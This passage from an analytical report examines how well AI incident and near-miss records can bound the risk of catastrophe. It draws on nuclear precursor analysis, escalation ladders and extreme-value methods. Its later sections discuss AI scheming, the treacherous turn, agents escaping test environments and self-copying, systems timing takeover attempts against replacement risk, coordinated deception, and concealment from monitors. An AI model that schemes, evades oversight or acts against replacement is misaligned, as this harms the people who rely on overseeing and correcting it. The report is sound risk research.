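A longer list of incidents would not lower the limit on the rate of catastrophe. If there had been 500 incidents, the limit on c would fall to 0.6 per cent, but the limit on the rate would still be 500 × 0.006 = 3 catastrophes a year. Each additional near miss makes incidents look less dangerous but more common, and the two changes cancel. The limit is too high to be informative, because nobody thinks the rate is above 3 a year.

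### Why the near misses cancel out

The cancellation does not depend on the rule of three. Suppose that incidents form a *Poisson process*, meaning that they happen at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate r. Suppose also that each incident escalates into a catastrophe with probability c, independently of the rest. Near misses then occur at the rate r(1 − c) and catastrophes at the rate rc, and in any given year the two counts are statistically independent. Mathematicians call this kind of splitting *thinning*.

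This result is surprising because a year with many near misses sounds dangerous. Suppose r is 50 and c is 2 per cent, so that a world has one catastrophe a year on average, and suppose it recovers each time. About 37 per cent of its years have no catastrophe, and the figure is the same among years with 40 near misses and among years with 60. A high count of near misses suggests that there were more incidents than usual, which makes a catastrophe more likely, but also that a larger share of them ended safely, which makes one less likely. In a Poisson process these effects balance exactly.

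In practice nobody knows r or c, and the same structure limits what they can learn. Write h for the hazard rate and m for the rate of near misses. The probability of k near misses and no catastrophe in T years is

[e^(−mT) × (mT)^k / k!] × e^(−hT).

The hazard rate appears only in the last term, which is the same whether k is 5 or 5,000. For one year and a hazard rate of 3, that term is 5 per cent, which gives the limit of 3 a year. The brackets contain m and everything to do with near misses.

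Estimating the hazard rate h from the number of near misses m requires a belief about c, the fraction of incidents that escalate to catastrophe. If someone already knows that one incident in a thousand escalates, fifty incidents a year would mean a hazard rate of 0.05, and a hundred would mean 0.1. But the figure of one in a thousand must come from somewhere other than the count.

Real incidents are less independent than this, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and clustering weakens the evidence. If the 50 incidents fell into 5 groups of 10, and the incidents in each group would all have escalated or ended safely together, there would be only 5 independent trials, and the upper limit on the chance that a group escalates would be about 45 per cent.

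### How much the prior matters

A Bayesian can produce a single estimate instead of an upper limit by starting with a *prior*, a spread of confidence over the possible values of c before seeing the data. A convenient family of priors is the *Beta distribution*. Beta(a, b) works as though one had already seen a escalations and b safe endings, so after n near misses the average estimate of c is

a / (a + b + n).

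Beta(1, 1) treats every value of c from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The table shows what happens when people with four different priors learn of the same 50 near misses in one year.

| Prior | Average estimate of c before | Average estimate of c after | Expected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all values equally likely | 50% | 1.9% | 0.96 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.98% | 0.49 |
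| Beta(0.1, 1) | 9% | 0.20% | 0.10 |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1% | 0.02% | 0.01 |

The estimates in the last column range from about one catastrophe a year to one a century, although they are all based on the same data. Each is close to a, the first number in its prior, because the yearly estimate, n × a / (a + b + n), is almost exactly a when n is large. People who use this method on a single year of incidents therefore get back roughly the value they chose for a. With 500 near misses in the year instead of 50, the top row would change from 0.96 to 0.996 and the bottom row would hardly change.

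Only a longer period of observation improves the estimate. If the 500 incidents came over ten years, at 50 a year, the rate in the top row would fall to 0.1 catastrophes a year and the rate in the bottom row to 0.001, which are still a hundredfold apart.

Neither of the extreme priors is believable. The uniform prior implies that, before seeing any data, we should expect half of all incidents to end in catastrophe, even though they include attempts to open a Bitcoin wallet. Beta(0.01, 1) has a more sensible average, but it implies an even chance that c is below 10⁻³⁰, and nobody can be that sure of anything about AI. A more natural prior treats every tenfold range of c, from one in a million up to one, as equally likely, which gives about 0.1 catastrophes a year. If the range starts at one in a billion instead, the estimate falls to 0.06, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle where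 the range should start.

Engineers accept estimates like these when they have a good source for the prior. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), a study of sudden losses of supply on an electricity grid, combines four years of records with priors for six classes of equipment. One cable link had tripped 53 times, so its estimate depends almost entirely on its own history. The wind farms had no recorded trips, so their estimates depend mostly on the prior. This is reasonable for wind farms because engineers have seen many similar pieces of equipment fail, but nobody has observed a class of events similar to AI catastrophes.

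### Scoring how close each incident came

One solution is to stop treating all incidents as equal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that a stricter judge, who counts borderline cases as harm, will find a higher rate of harm, which may make a small test informative again. But the test then measures borderline cases, and using them as evidence about something worse requires knowing how close each one came to it.

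The nuclear industry has worked on this problem for almost fifty years. In 1978 a committee reviewing the *Reactor Safety Study*, a large American assessment of the risk of reactor accidents, recommended that regulators analyse the warning events that plants were already reporting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to do so in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme studies *accident precursors*, which are events that complete part of the path to an accident, in this case damage to a reactor's core.

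The method starts from what went wrong and estimates the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. The core will be damaged only if the emergency generators fail (1 chance in 50), a steam-driven pump also fails (1 in 20), and the crew can't restore power in time (1 in 100). The product of the three, 1 in 100,000, is the *conditional core damage probability*. If the generators had been out of service for repairs that day, the probability would have been 1 in 2,000. The two incidents might look identical to someone outside the plant, even though core damage was fifty times more likely in the second.

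The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the usual threshold for a precursor at a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. Events that reach one in a thousand are "significant" precursors, which the agency reports to Congress. Analysts calculate these chances with a computer model of each plant. If equipment was broken but nothing happened that required it, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

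Most reported events turn out to matter very little. In the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts started with 165 event reports and set aside 141 after a first reading. They eventually found ten precursors, including one that no plant had reported as an event. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant shut down the reactor and took 41 minutes to put out, but it did not count as a precursor. The analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, below the threshold for an event of that kind at that plant. Over ten years they found 74 precursors, but two of these carried about 65 per cent of the total risk, so the count alone is a poor measure of the decade's risk.

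The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaigning group, gives the figures for a longer period, 1969 to 2005, in its post *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*.

| Chance of core damage, given the event | Number of events |
|---|---|
| All events and conditions reviewed | 63,005 |
| Above 1 in a million | 262 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | 237 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
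| Above 1 in 100 | 5 |
| Above 1 in 10 | 3 |

Adding up the probabilities gives a rough estimate of how many core-damage accidents to expect from such a record. Even if every event was only just above its threshold, the total is about 0.36 accidents. The three worst events account for 0.30 of that, and the other 63,002 for only about 0.06.

This avoids the cancellation because the extra information comes from outside the list of near misses. Emergency generators and pumps break down often, and engineers test them regularly, so they know roughly how likely the remaining barriers were to fail. *The fair reward problem* (2019), a paper on judging performance when luck matters a lot, points out that nuclear power is unusual in having such detailed models. Analysts need these models to learn more from a precursor than from any other near miss, and have used them to find hundreds of precursors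 worth studying in an industry with very few accidents.

### A ladder without its top rungs

AI incidents also differ in how far they go, so one could try to arrange them in the same way. Suppose that an agent oversteps its task in 1,000 cases in one year. In 100 of these it gets out of its test environment, in 10 it takes over an outside system, and in 1 it copies itself to computers that its makers don't control. For this to become a catastrophe, the copies would have to spread faster than people could remove them, and people would then have to permanently fail to regain control.

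| Step | Observed | Plausible range for the chance of taking it (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| From overstepping to leaving the test environment | 100 of 1,000 | 8–12% |
| From leaving to taking over an outside system | 10 of 100 | 5–18% |
| From taking over a system to copying itself elsewhere | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| From copying itself to spreading out of control | 0 of 1 | 0–98% |
| From spreading to permanent loss of control | 0 of 0 | 0–100% |

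The hazard rate is the number of incidents a year multiplied by the chance of each step. The observed steps give 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one case a year at the fourth rung. If the last two steps also have a chance of 1 in 10 each, the hazard rate is 0.01 a year, or one catastrophe a century. If each has a chance of 1 in 2, it is one every four years. If each has a chance of 1 in 1,000, it is one every million years. All three guesses fit the record about equally well.

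More data would first improve the estimates for the steps that people already understand best. A tenfold increase in incidents would narrow the range for leaving the test environment to 9.4–10.6 per cent, while permanent loss of control would probably still have no trials. Grading incidents by severity does not change the fact that fewer of them reach each later step. Without some assumption or outside knowledge about the last steps, the upper limit on the hazard rate is still about 3 a year.

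The one-in-ten pattern is a weak guide to the missing steps because each step depends on different things. Whether an agent leaves a test environment depends mainly on how its makers set up the network, while regaining control of a spreading system would depend on cooperation from governments and computer companies, and on how much of the economy relies on the system by then. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the path to extinction in a similar way, from the initial hazard through large-scale spread and failed intervention to failed recovery. They insist that each step needs its own argument, and they decline to give a probability for the whole path.

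The steps also depend on one another. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists this dependence among the main obstacles to putting numbers on AI risk. Suppose three safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a million, but if a single weakness causes all the failures, they fail together 1 time in 100. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the safety of AI agents, describes a related result from 2020. Without assumptions about how component failures depend on each other, testing the components separately gives no better guarantee than testing the whole system, even if the system fails only when every component fails.

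Differences in skill between agents could mislead an analyst who extrapolates from one barrier to the rest. Suppose that 99 per cent of agents are clumsy and get past any barrier 5 per cent of the time, while 1 per cent are skilled and get past 90 per cent of the time. About 6 per cent of all agents pass the first barrier. Those that pass are more likely to be skilled, so the share of remaining agents that pass rises to 18 per cent at the second barrier, 70 per cent at the third and 89 per cent at the fourth. An analyst who had data for only the first barrier, and assumed that the others were equally strong, would expect about 1 agent in 85,000 to get past all four. The true figure is about 1 in 150.

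### Extending a curve beyond the data

When the most severe kinds of event have never happened, statisticians sometimes fit a curve to the severity of the events they have and extend it. Many kinds of disaster roughly follow a *power law*, in which each tenfold increase in size makes events rarer by the same factor. If AI systems caused 100 fatal accidents a year, of which 10 killed at least ten people and 1 killed at least a hundred, that factor would be 10. If the pattern continued, accidents that killed at least a billion people would happen about once every ten million years.

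Small errors in the factor compound over seven tenfold steps. With only 100 accidents to fit, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 16. An accident with a billion deaths would then be expected once in about 160,000 years at one end of the range, and once in about 630 million years at the other. These figures allow only for chance variation in the data, and they hold only if the line stays straight from a hundred deaths, the largest accident in the record, to a billion.

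A line fitted to small incidents can overestimate or underestimate the rate of much larger ones. Some accidents have a natural limit, since a faulty self-driving car can kill the people in and around it but not a whole country. Other extreme events are much larger than the smaller ones would suggest, because some additional process takes over. The complexity researcher Didier Sornette called these *dragon kings*. A loss of control over AI would be one if it happened, because an agent that spreads by itself does damage in a different way from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The chatbot's errors therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a loss of control is.

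Even the nuclear record has few major accidents from which to estimate a rate. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) had only three major power plant accidents to compare with calculated accident rates: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. It therefore extended the analysis to 99 events of all sizes at nuclear facilities since 1952. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) collected more than three times as many accidents as studies that rely on the official international scale. It also raises a problem that more data can't solve, which is that the industry changes its plants after each accident, so the next one happens at a somewhat different plant.

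AI has far more incidents, but the available measures of severity are poor.

- *RiskNet* (2026) sorted 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and found something close to a power law. But the quantity that follows it is the number of reports about each incident, which measures publicity and not harm.
- The MIT AI Incident Tracker does rate harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses its data, treats the ratings as ordinal. A higher rating means a worse incident, but nobody can say how many times worse, so there is no scale on which to extend a line.
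- *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weighted incidents with self-driving vehicles from 2014 to 2025 by severity. It found that 96 per cent were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial", too few to show much about the serious end.

Extrapolation works better over short distances and within one kind of event. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict from a limited test how badly a model will behave once it has answered many more queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) checked a similar method on 7,725 harmful requests. It used 30 per cent of them to forecast the model's riskiest response among the rest, and reports that the approach works. The forecast covered requests of the same kind, in a set little more than twice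 the size of the test, and the researchers could check it against the actual responses. These methods could greatly improve estimates of the incident rate, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about the escalation probability.

### Ratios from other industries

One shortcut is to take the escalation probability from a field where accidents are common. Safety managers often quote the number of near misses per accident, and *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, a forum post about global risks, collects several of these figures. The lowest is 50 to 100, and others are 300, 600 and, for unplanned maintenance, 3,000. The post uses 100, on the grounds that the most dangerous kinds of near miss will account for most of the risk. It estimates that the world has about one potential global catastrophe a year, and concludes that a real one could happen within 50 to 100 years.

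One reader redid the calculation with other numbers that seemed equally reasonable. Assuming one near miss for every year of cold war and one nuclear winter per 100 near misses, the reader got a 63 per cent chance of nuclear winter per century. Assuming one near miss every ten years and one nuclear winter per 3,000 near misses, the chance was 0.21 per cent. These estimates differ by a factor of 300, which is a wide range for a method meant to reduce uncertainty. Another reader doubted that we can learn much from 1950s figures about a world that has changed so much since.

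In the American reactor record, the ratio of near misses to accidents depends mostly on what people count as a near miss. Between 1969 and 2005, one commercial power reactor, at Three Mile Island, had a core-damage accident. If every event that the analysts reviewed counts as a near miss, the ratio for those years is about 63,000 to 1. If only events with an estimated chance of core damage above one in a million count, it is about 260 to 1, and with a threshold of one in a thousand it is about 25 to 1.

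Reporting also changes the ratio of near misses to accidents. If a factory has 100 near misses for every accident but its workers report only 30, the recorded ratio is 30 to 1. A campaign that persuades them to report 90 will triple that ratio without making anybody safer. Good safety barriers also raise the ratio, because they prevent accidents but leave many of the near misses. A ratio from one industry therefore partly reflects that industry's barriers, and nobody knows which barriers AI would have against a catastrophe or how well they would work.

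Estimating the number of catastrophes from a ratio of near misses to catastrophes gives close to meaningless results for AI, because they depend on the assumed ratio and on what counts as one near miss. METR's catalogue of 44 agent incidents would imply 0.44 expected catastrophes at a ratio of 100 near misses per catastrophe, and 0.015 at a ratio of 3,000. At the ratio of 100, the attack on Hugging Face would add 0.01 if it counts as one near miss, or 7 if each of the 700 agents that took part counts as one.

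A more basic objection is that a ratio of near misses to catastrophes cannot be calculated without at least one catastrophe to count. Industries learned these ratios by counting both near misses and accidents such as crashes and injuries, which happen every year. Borrowing a ratio from another industry amounts to choosing a prior for c while making it look like a measurement.

### Risk models built for AI

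Since 2025, several groups have tried to estimate AI risk numerically, as engineers do for nuclear reactors. Most of their models multiply a rate by a chain of conditional probabilities. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), assessors multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, apply the approach in most detail to cyberattacks. They estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each stage of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage results. They then estimate how much AI increases each of these.

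Incident data play a small part in this. Murray and colleagues say data on actual harm from AI are too scarce to check their models properly, so they rely on panels of experts and have experimented with language models as additional estimators. They mention biological weapons as an exception, because the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the rate. This is the rule of three again, and it has the same weakness, since ten years without an attack can exclude only rates above about 0.3 a year.

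*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explains why the reactor method does not transfer easily to AI. The method assumes that engineers can list in advance the ways a system may fail. They can roughly do this for a reactor, which has known parts and one main job, but a general-purpose AI system has no fixed job and can fail in ways that hide the error. An analyst who leaves out a path to disaster unknowingly gives it a probability of zero.

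Some models update on incidents, and they work best for losses that happen often. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes a chain for ordinary computer security, from attempted break-ins to the few that cause a serious loss. The probability of each step starts with a Beta prior based on the industry's experience, and a company updates it as it investigates its own cases. The company can later compare the predicted number of serious losses with the actual number. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the chance that a failure becomes a harm, which is close to c. It suggests that organisations update this estimate as incidents accumulate. Its main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system failed and whose losses are public. Estimates of the chance that a trading error becomes a large loss can draw on real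 losses like these, but there are no such cases for a catastrophe as defined here.

Insurers face this problem too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes their basic calculation as severity × probability × usage. It expects claims data to improve quickly, but also to go out of date quickly because the technology keeps changing. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) considers what insurers call a catastrophe, in which one fault harms many customers at once. It finds no history of losses that would show how strongly claims are linked, even for these events, which are far milder than the catastrophes this report considers. It suggests using cloud outages as a substitute.

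The most thorough use of the incident record so far concerns the lowest steps of the ladder. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) divides the chance that an agent escapes its limits in a given run into two parts: the chance that it tries something outside those limits, and the chance that its surroundings let the action succeed. A company can reduce the first by training the agent differently and the second by securing its network, so it matters which part is large. In one experiment that Bouke cites, agents tried a prohibited action in 82 per cent of runs and succeeded in 41 per cent of all runs, or half of those in which they tried. In another, they tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3.

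The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose that on every attempt an agent has a 1 per cent chance of escaping and a 1 per cent chance of finishing its task properly, and that it stops once it does either. If it is allowed up to ten attempts, the chance that it escapes is about 9 per cent. If both chances are 10 per cent, it is about 45 per cent. Readers therefore can't compare the escape rates from two tests unless they know how many attempts each test allowed.

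Bouke examined 22 incident reports and 102 published tests from January 2025 to September 2026, and none of the tests reported everything needed to estimate these probabilities. Only 23 of the tests distinguished, even partly, between attempts that the surroundings blocked and attempts that succeeded. The incident reports have a similar gap, because people wrote them after an attempt had succeeded and did not record how many others had failed. In 19 of the 22 cases, an environment that should have been closed had an open connection to the internet. This suggests that poor isolation was a large part of the problem, but without a count of failed attempts, we can't estimate how often isolation works.

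The audit did produce one useful number. OpenAI had reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their secret message board. Bouke calculates from this that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. This is evidence about what drives agents to break rules, and a company could act on it by removing impossible tasks from its tests.

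*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) argues that existing warning signs measure isolated failures, with no agreed way to combine them. It proposes 13 measurements of an AI system's motives, its ability to do harm and its skill at evading monitoring, and concludes that its results suggest the risk of losing control can be predicted before anything happens. The measurements may correctly rank systems by how dangerous they are, but turning that ranking into a yearly rate would require at least a few cases in which people had lost control, or separate tests of how well they could regain it.

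## Would failed attempts come before a successful one?

A faulty system fails by accident, and chance determines whether the failure escalates. Its near misses and disasters therefore come from the same process, so people can learn about one from the other. But a system that wanted to take over could wait until its prospects were good, and the escalation probability, c, would then depend on its own judgement.

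Suppose that in one world AI systems make up to 230 attempts to take over, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and in another they make a single attempt with a 90 per cent chance. In both worlds, the chance that some attempt succeeds is about 90 per cent. But people in the first world will probably see dozens of failures beforehand, which gives them time to act, while people in the second have a 10 per cent chance of seeing one.

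If the first attempt has a chance c of succeeding, the chance that a failure comes first is 1 − c. If first attempts are usually hasty, several years without an attempt are good evidence that no system is trying. But if systems usually prepare well first, people should expect such years whether or not a system is waiting. Researchers call this waiting *scheming*, meaning that a system behaves well in training and testing so that it can gain power later.

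### The most overconfident system goes first

The best-known argument that failed attempts would come first is in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024), a post by a pseudonymous writer who doubts that AI could conquer the world. The title refers to a character in an online game who charged at the monsters while his teammates were still planning their attack, and got them all killed.

The post presents a thought experiment in which a thousand AI systems are all secretly plotting against humanity. Each estimates how many years it must prepare to have a good chance of winning, say 80 per cent. The correct answer is ten years. The estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two, so about two thirds fall between eight and twelve. Each system attacks once it has prepared for as long as it estimated.

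Most of the thousand would wait roughly long enough, but the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest guess. Among a thousand guesses, the lowest is usually more than three standard deviations below the average. In titotal's simulations, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years (the average was 3.5) and never came close to ten years. A system that attacks with a third of the preparation it needs will probably fail, and its failure warns everybody about the other 999.

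With only ten systems, the most likely date moved to 7.5 years, and the first attacker was still almost never ready. With three, titotal found a decent chance that the first attack would come on time. Each system independently has a 1 in 2 chance of attacking early, so the chance that none does is about 1 in 1,000 for ten systems and 1 in 8 for three.

In a second version, developers release the systems one after another over five years. As the technology improves, the preparation a system needs falls from ten years to one, and the typical error falls from three years to one. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early. The least capable systems are also released first, so the better planners arrive too late to stop them from alerting people to the danger.

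titotal presents these simulations as illustrations, not predictions. The assumption that carries the most weight is that some systems will be badly wrong about their own chances. That is plausible, since high ability in one field often goes with foolishness in another (several Nobel laureates have believed in psychic powers), and conquering the world is a task that no system could rehearse without risking exposure.

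Even a system that judged its chances perfectly might attack early. Suppose it would have an 80 per cent chance of success after waiting ten years, but each year there is a 20 per cent chance that its developers replace it. It has only an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten years, so waiting gives it about a 9 per cent chance of success. If it had a 10 per cent chance today, it would do better to try now, even though it would probably fail. AI companies replace their models often, so the risk of being replaced could lead to failed attempts as readily as overconfidence could.

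### The treacherous turn

But the system loses little by waiting if it expects its replacement to want the same things, because the replacement can still achieve them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) included this possibility in its account of the *treacherous turn*, in which a system cooperates while it is weak, does so more convincingly as it becomes more intelligent, and strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

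Bostrom introduces the idea with a story about a misleading safety record. Driverless lorries crash and military drones kill the wrong people, and investigators blame the machines' poor judgement. Better systems make fewer of these mistakes, so people conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a system with general intelligence, test it in a closed environment, see it behave well, and release it. The falling accident rate was evidence about accidents, but not about what a capable system would do once nobody could stop it.

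In one variant of the story, a system deliberately malfunctions in an interesting or reassuring way. Its developers shut it down, believe they have learned from the failure, and put more trust in the next system, which has similar goals. In another variant, the system's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. It does this by being helpful until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Monitoring for deception would find nothing before that point, because the system would not yet be hiding anything.

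Training could also reward patience. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes an imaginary system called Alex that understands how its developers train it and what they reward. While people remain in control, Alex gets the most reward by always appearing safe, though it may secretly manipulate them where their judgement is poor. In this account, Alex learns to be patient because visible misbehaviour lowers its reward, so it doesn't need an unusual temperament.

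*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers its title question with "maybe". Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, deny that it would make a clumsy attempt that people could defeat at the last second. They conclude that any clear disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. They also doubt that danger grows in proportion to ability, such that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would destroy a tenth of the planet. There may be no stage at which systems are capable enough to do something unmistakably alarming but still weak enough to be harmless.

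This is compatible with titotal's model for weak systems. The disagreement is about how long the intermediate stage lasts. Suppose serious attempts average two a year during this stage. The chance of at least one attempt that people survive is then 98 per cent if the stage lasts two years, but 15 per cent if capabilities grow so fast that it lasts a month.

titotal concedes that very fast growth would break the argument, and found a gradual case that breaks it too. Systems appear over fifty years, the preparation they need falls from 100 years to one, and their typical error falls from ten years to a tenth of a year. The early systems are wildly overconfident, but even the most optimistic of them plans to wait for decades, and by then later systems have arrived that need only a year and know it. The first attack is then well prepared. If the starting figure is 70 years instead of 100, an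 early system attacks too soon and fails. A change that small can reverse the result, so the simulation is better at identifying what matters than at predicting what will happen.

### Mutineers who keep quiet

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reached the no-warning conclusion with a different argument, in an online exchange from the time of GPT-3. He expected the first very capable systems to resemble one another closely. He argued that training such a system costs far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies. Most organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train a rival, and those that train their own will copy a method that has already worked. Developers will also use the first system to help build the next.

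Hubinger argued that if those systems were deceptive, they would probably all be deceptive in similar ways, could coordinate easily, and would act together when people could no longer recover. He therefore expected, by default, no warning shot for deception, meaning no case of a deployed system causing obvious harm through deception. A laboratory demonstration wouldn't count, just as studying meltdowns in a laboratory is different from having Chernobyl as an example.

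One critic replied that this requires a sudden jump in ability. If systems improve gradually, people should see incompetent deception before competent deception. The critic also thought that similarity between AI systems would remove only one source of warnings, an honest AI exposing a dishonest one. A system could still bungle its plan, or attempt a weak plan because its developers were about to replace it. Hubinger answered that similarity makes both less likely, since a coordinated plan is harder to bungle and a system has less reason to fear replacement by one that shares its goals.

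Daniel Kokotajlo then pointed out that an absence of failed attempts doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. He distinguished a system's ability to take over the world, its ability to deceive, and its ability to judge whether it could succeed yet. All three may improve gradually, but if the last two arrive first, no system will try until it is likely to win, and the first attempt will succeed. He compared this to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The captain may get no warning, even though nothing about the crew changed suddenly, because the mutineers keep quiet until they have enough support.

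The critic accepted this for attempts to take over the world but thought it mattered little. People constantly deceive each other for money or convenience, and the critic expected AI systems to do the same well before they could take over. A system might, for example, trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Kokotajlo objected that the executive would find out and shut the system down, so a system with long-term plans would have good reason not to try it.

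They eventually quantified their disagreement. The critic estimated how likely people were to see each kind of warning, assuming that progress was gradual and that capable systems were widely used before anyone solved the problem.

| Kind of warning | Critic's example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, mostly to reputation | A cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under the rug | 95% |
| Harm comparable to a crime | A system that runs a company embezzles from it | 90% |
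| Major harm | A system secretly plans and carries out the bombing of an "enemy building" | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | | 20% |

The last row matters most here. Even the participant who most expected warnings thought a failed takeover attempt was unlikely, so much of the disagreement was over what counts as a warning shot. Kokotajlo's argument is sound within its limits, but it depends on the order in which the three abilities arrive, and gradual progress alone doesn't determine that order.

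### A thousand copies can behave like three systems

Hubinger's point about similarity also shows the main weakness in titotal's model, which treats the thousand guesses as independent. Copies of one AI have had the same training, so they would probably share many of the same mistakes. If the AI overestimates human defences, every copy will tend to wait too long.

Let ρ be the correlation between any two systems' errors. Each error then has a part that all the systems share and a part of its own, and only the individual parts can make one system strike before the rest. The lowest of a thousand independent draws falls on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so with titotal's figures the expected date of the first strike is

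10 − 2 × √(1 − ρ) × 3.24.

| Correlation between errors | Expected first strike | Chance that nobody strikes before ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | Practically zero |
| 0.5 | 5.4 years | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.0 years | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.4 years | 37% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the most impatient system strikes about two years, rather than six and a half, before the date the systems collectively expect to be ready. That collective estimate can be wrong, typically by about 1.9 years. If the estimate is twelve years, the first strike comes at about ten, when the attacker is ready, but if the estimate is eight, the first strike comes at about six.

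A thousand systems with this correlation give almost the same results as three independent ones, which have an expected first strike at 8.3 years and a 12.5 per cent chance of no early strike. The number of AI systems is therefore a poor guide to how much warning people will get. An attack after eight years is also more dangerous than one after three and a half. An attacker has an 80 per cent chance of winning at ten years, so one that attacks slightly earlier might still win.

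Nobody has measured this correlation for anything like a takeover attempt. Copies of a model start out identical, but developers adapt them to different jobs and they see different information. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the agents did not all act alike. Wijk and colleagues describe one that worked out what another was doing, called it malicious and refused to take part. But the agents also shared discoveries on a message board, and such communication would make their errors more alike even if their training had not.

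### When the witnesses see nothing

If a system hides its scheming successfully, there is no incident to record, so the attempts that people observe will be disproportionately clumsy. Suppose that 100 systems are scheming, 80 clumsily and 20 skilfully, and that monitoring catches 90 per cent of the clumsy ones but only 5 per cent of the skilled ones. The record will contain 73 cases, one of them skilled. Somebody who studied only those cases would conclude that schemers are nearly always clumsy, although a fifth of them are skilled.

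Survival censoring removes catastrophes from the record because no one survives to report them, but it leaves the near misses. If an AI system conceals the early stages of a deliberate attempt, those stages are missing from the record too, even though every possible witness is alive and may be watching the system.

Concealment is also worse for inference than survival censoring. If Thomas is right, survival is itself evidence of safety. But concealment can make a lack of observed incidents nearly uninformative, as people wrongly feared the anthropic shadow would, because a world with skilled schemers is about as likely to produce such a record as a world with none. Unlike survival censoring, though, concealment may be reversible, because a better search of the logs may find what an earlier one missed.

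Developers' responses to scheming could strengthen the filter. *Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be when they first emerge?* argues that once people catch a model scheming, they will stop using it, train the behaviour away, or show it that it was caught so that scheming looks unattractive. Scheming that lasts would then first appear when models are roughly capable enough to succeed at it. Similarly, generations of hand weeding have left farmers with weeds that look like the crop.

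This argument also predicts that people will catch some schemers early on, and those cases would be warnings. When the cases stop, people won't be able to tell from the outside whether training removed all the scheming or only the kind they could detect.

Tom Davidson, replying to the suggestion that weak schemers might behave well, is more confident that people would find evidence. He argues that people could put well-behaved schemers to work on better tests and on tools for inspecting a model's internals, then use these to catch the next generation. A new model would have to be much smarter than its predecessor to defeat, on the first try, checks that the predecessor had spent a long time designing. This is a good reply if each generation is only slightly better than the last and does the work honestly. But a schemer that shared its successor's goals could leave a gap in the checks, though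 it would risk someone noticing.

### What a quiet record is worth

We can combine these arguments by comparing three hypotheses. Current systems may be mostly safe, meaning that none aims to take over. They may be *misaligned*, with aims that conflict with their makers' intentions, and pursue those aims clumsily. Or they may be misaligned and patient. The probabilities below are invented but follow the arguments above.

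| Hypothesis | Starting confidence | Chance of a quiet record | Chance of a record with failed attempts | Confidence after a quiet record | Confidence after failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe | 50% | 95% | 5% | 66% | 9% |
| Misaligned and clumsy | 25% | 10% | 90% | 3% | 82% |
| Misaligned and patient | 25% | 90% | 10% | 31% | 9% |

Safe systems get a 5 per cent chance of apparent attempts because people might mistake an accident for an attempt. Patient systems get 10 per cent because one copy might act before the others, or stage the kind of reassuring failure Bostrom describes.

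A quiet record nearly eliminates the clumsy hypothesis and lowers the total probability of misalignment from 50 to 34 per cent. But it raises the probability of patient misalignment from 25 to 31 per cent, because a quiet record is almost as likely if systems are patient as if they are safe. If it were equally likely in both cases, no quiet record, however long, could raise the probability of safety above two in three, because safety started out only twice as probable as patient misalignment.

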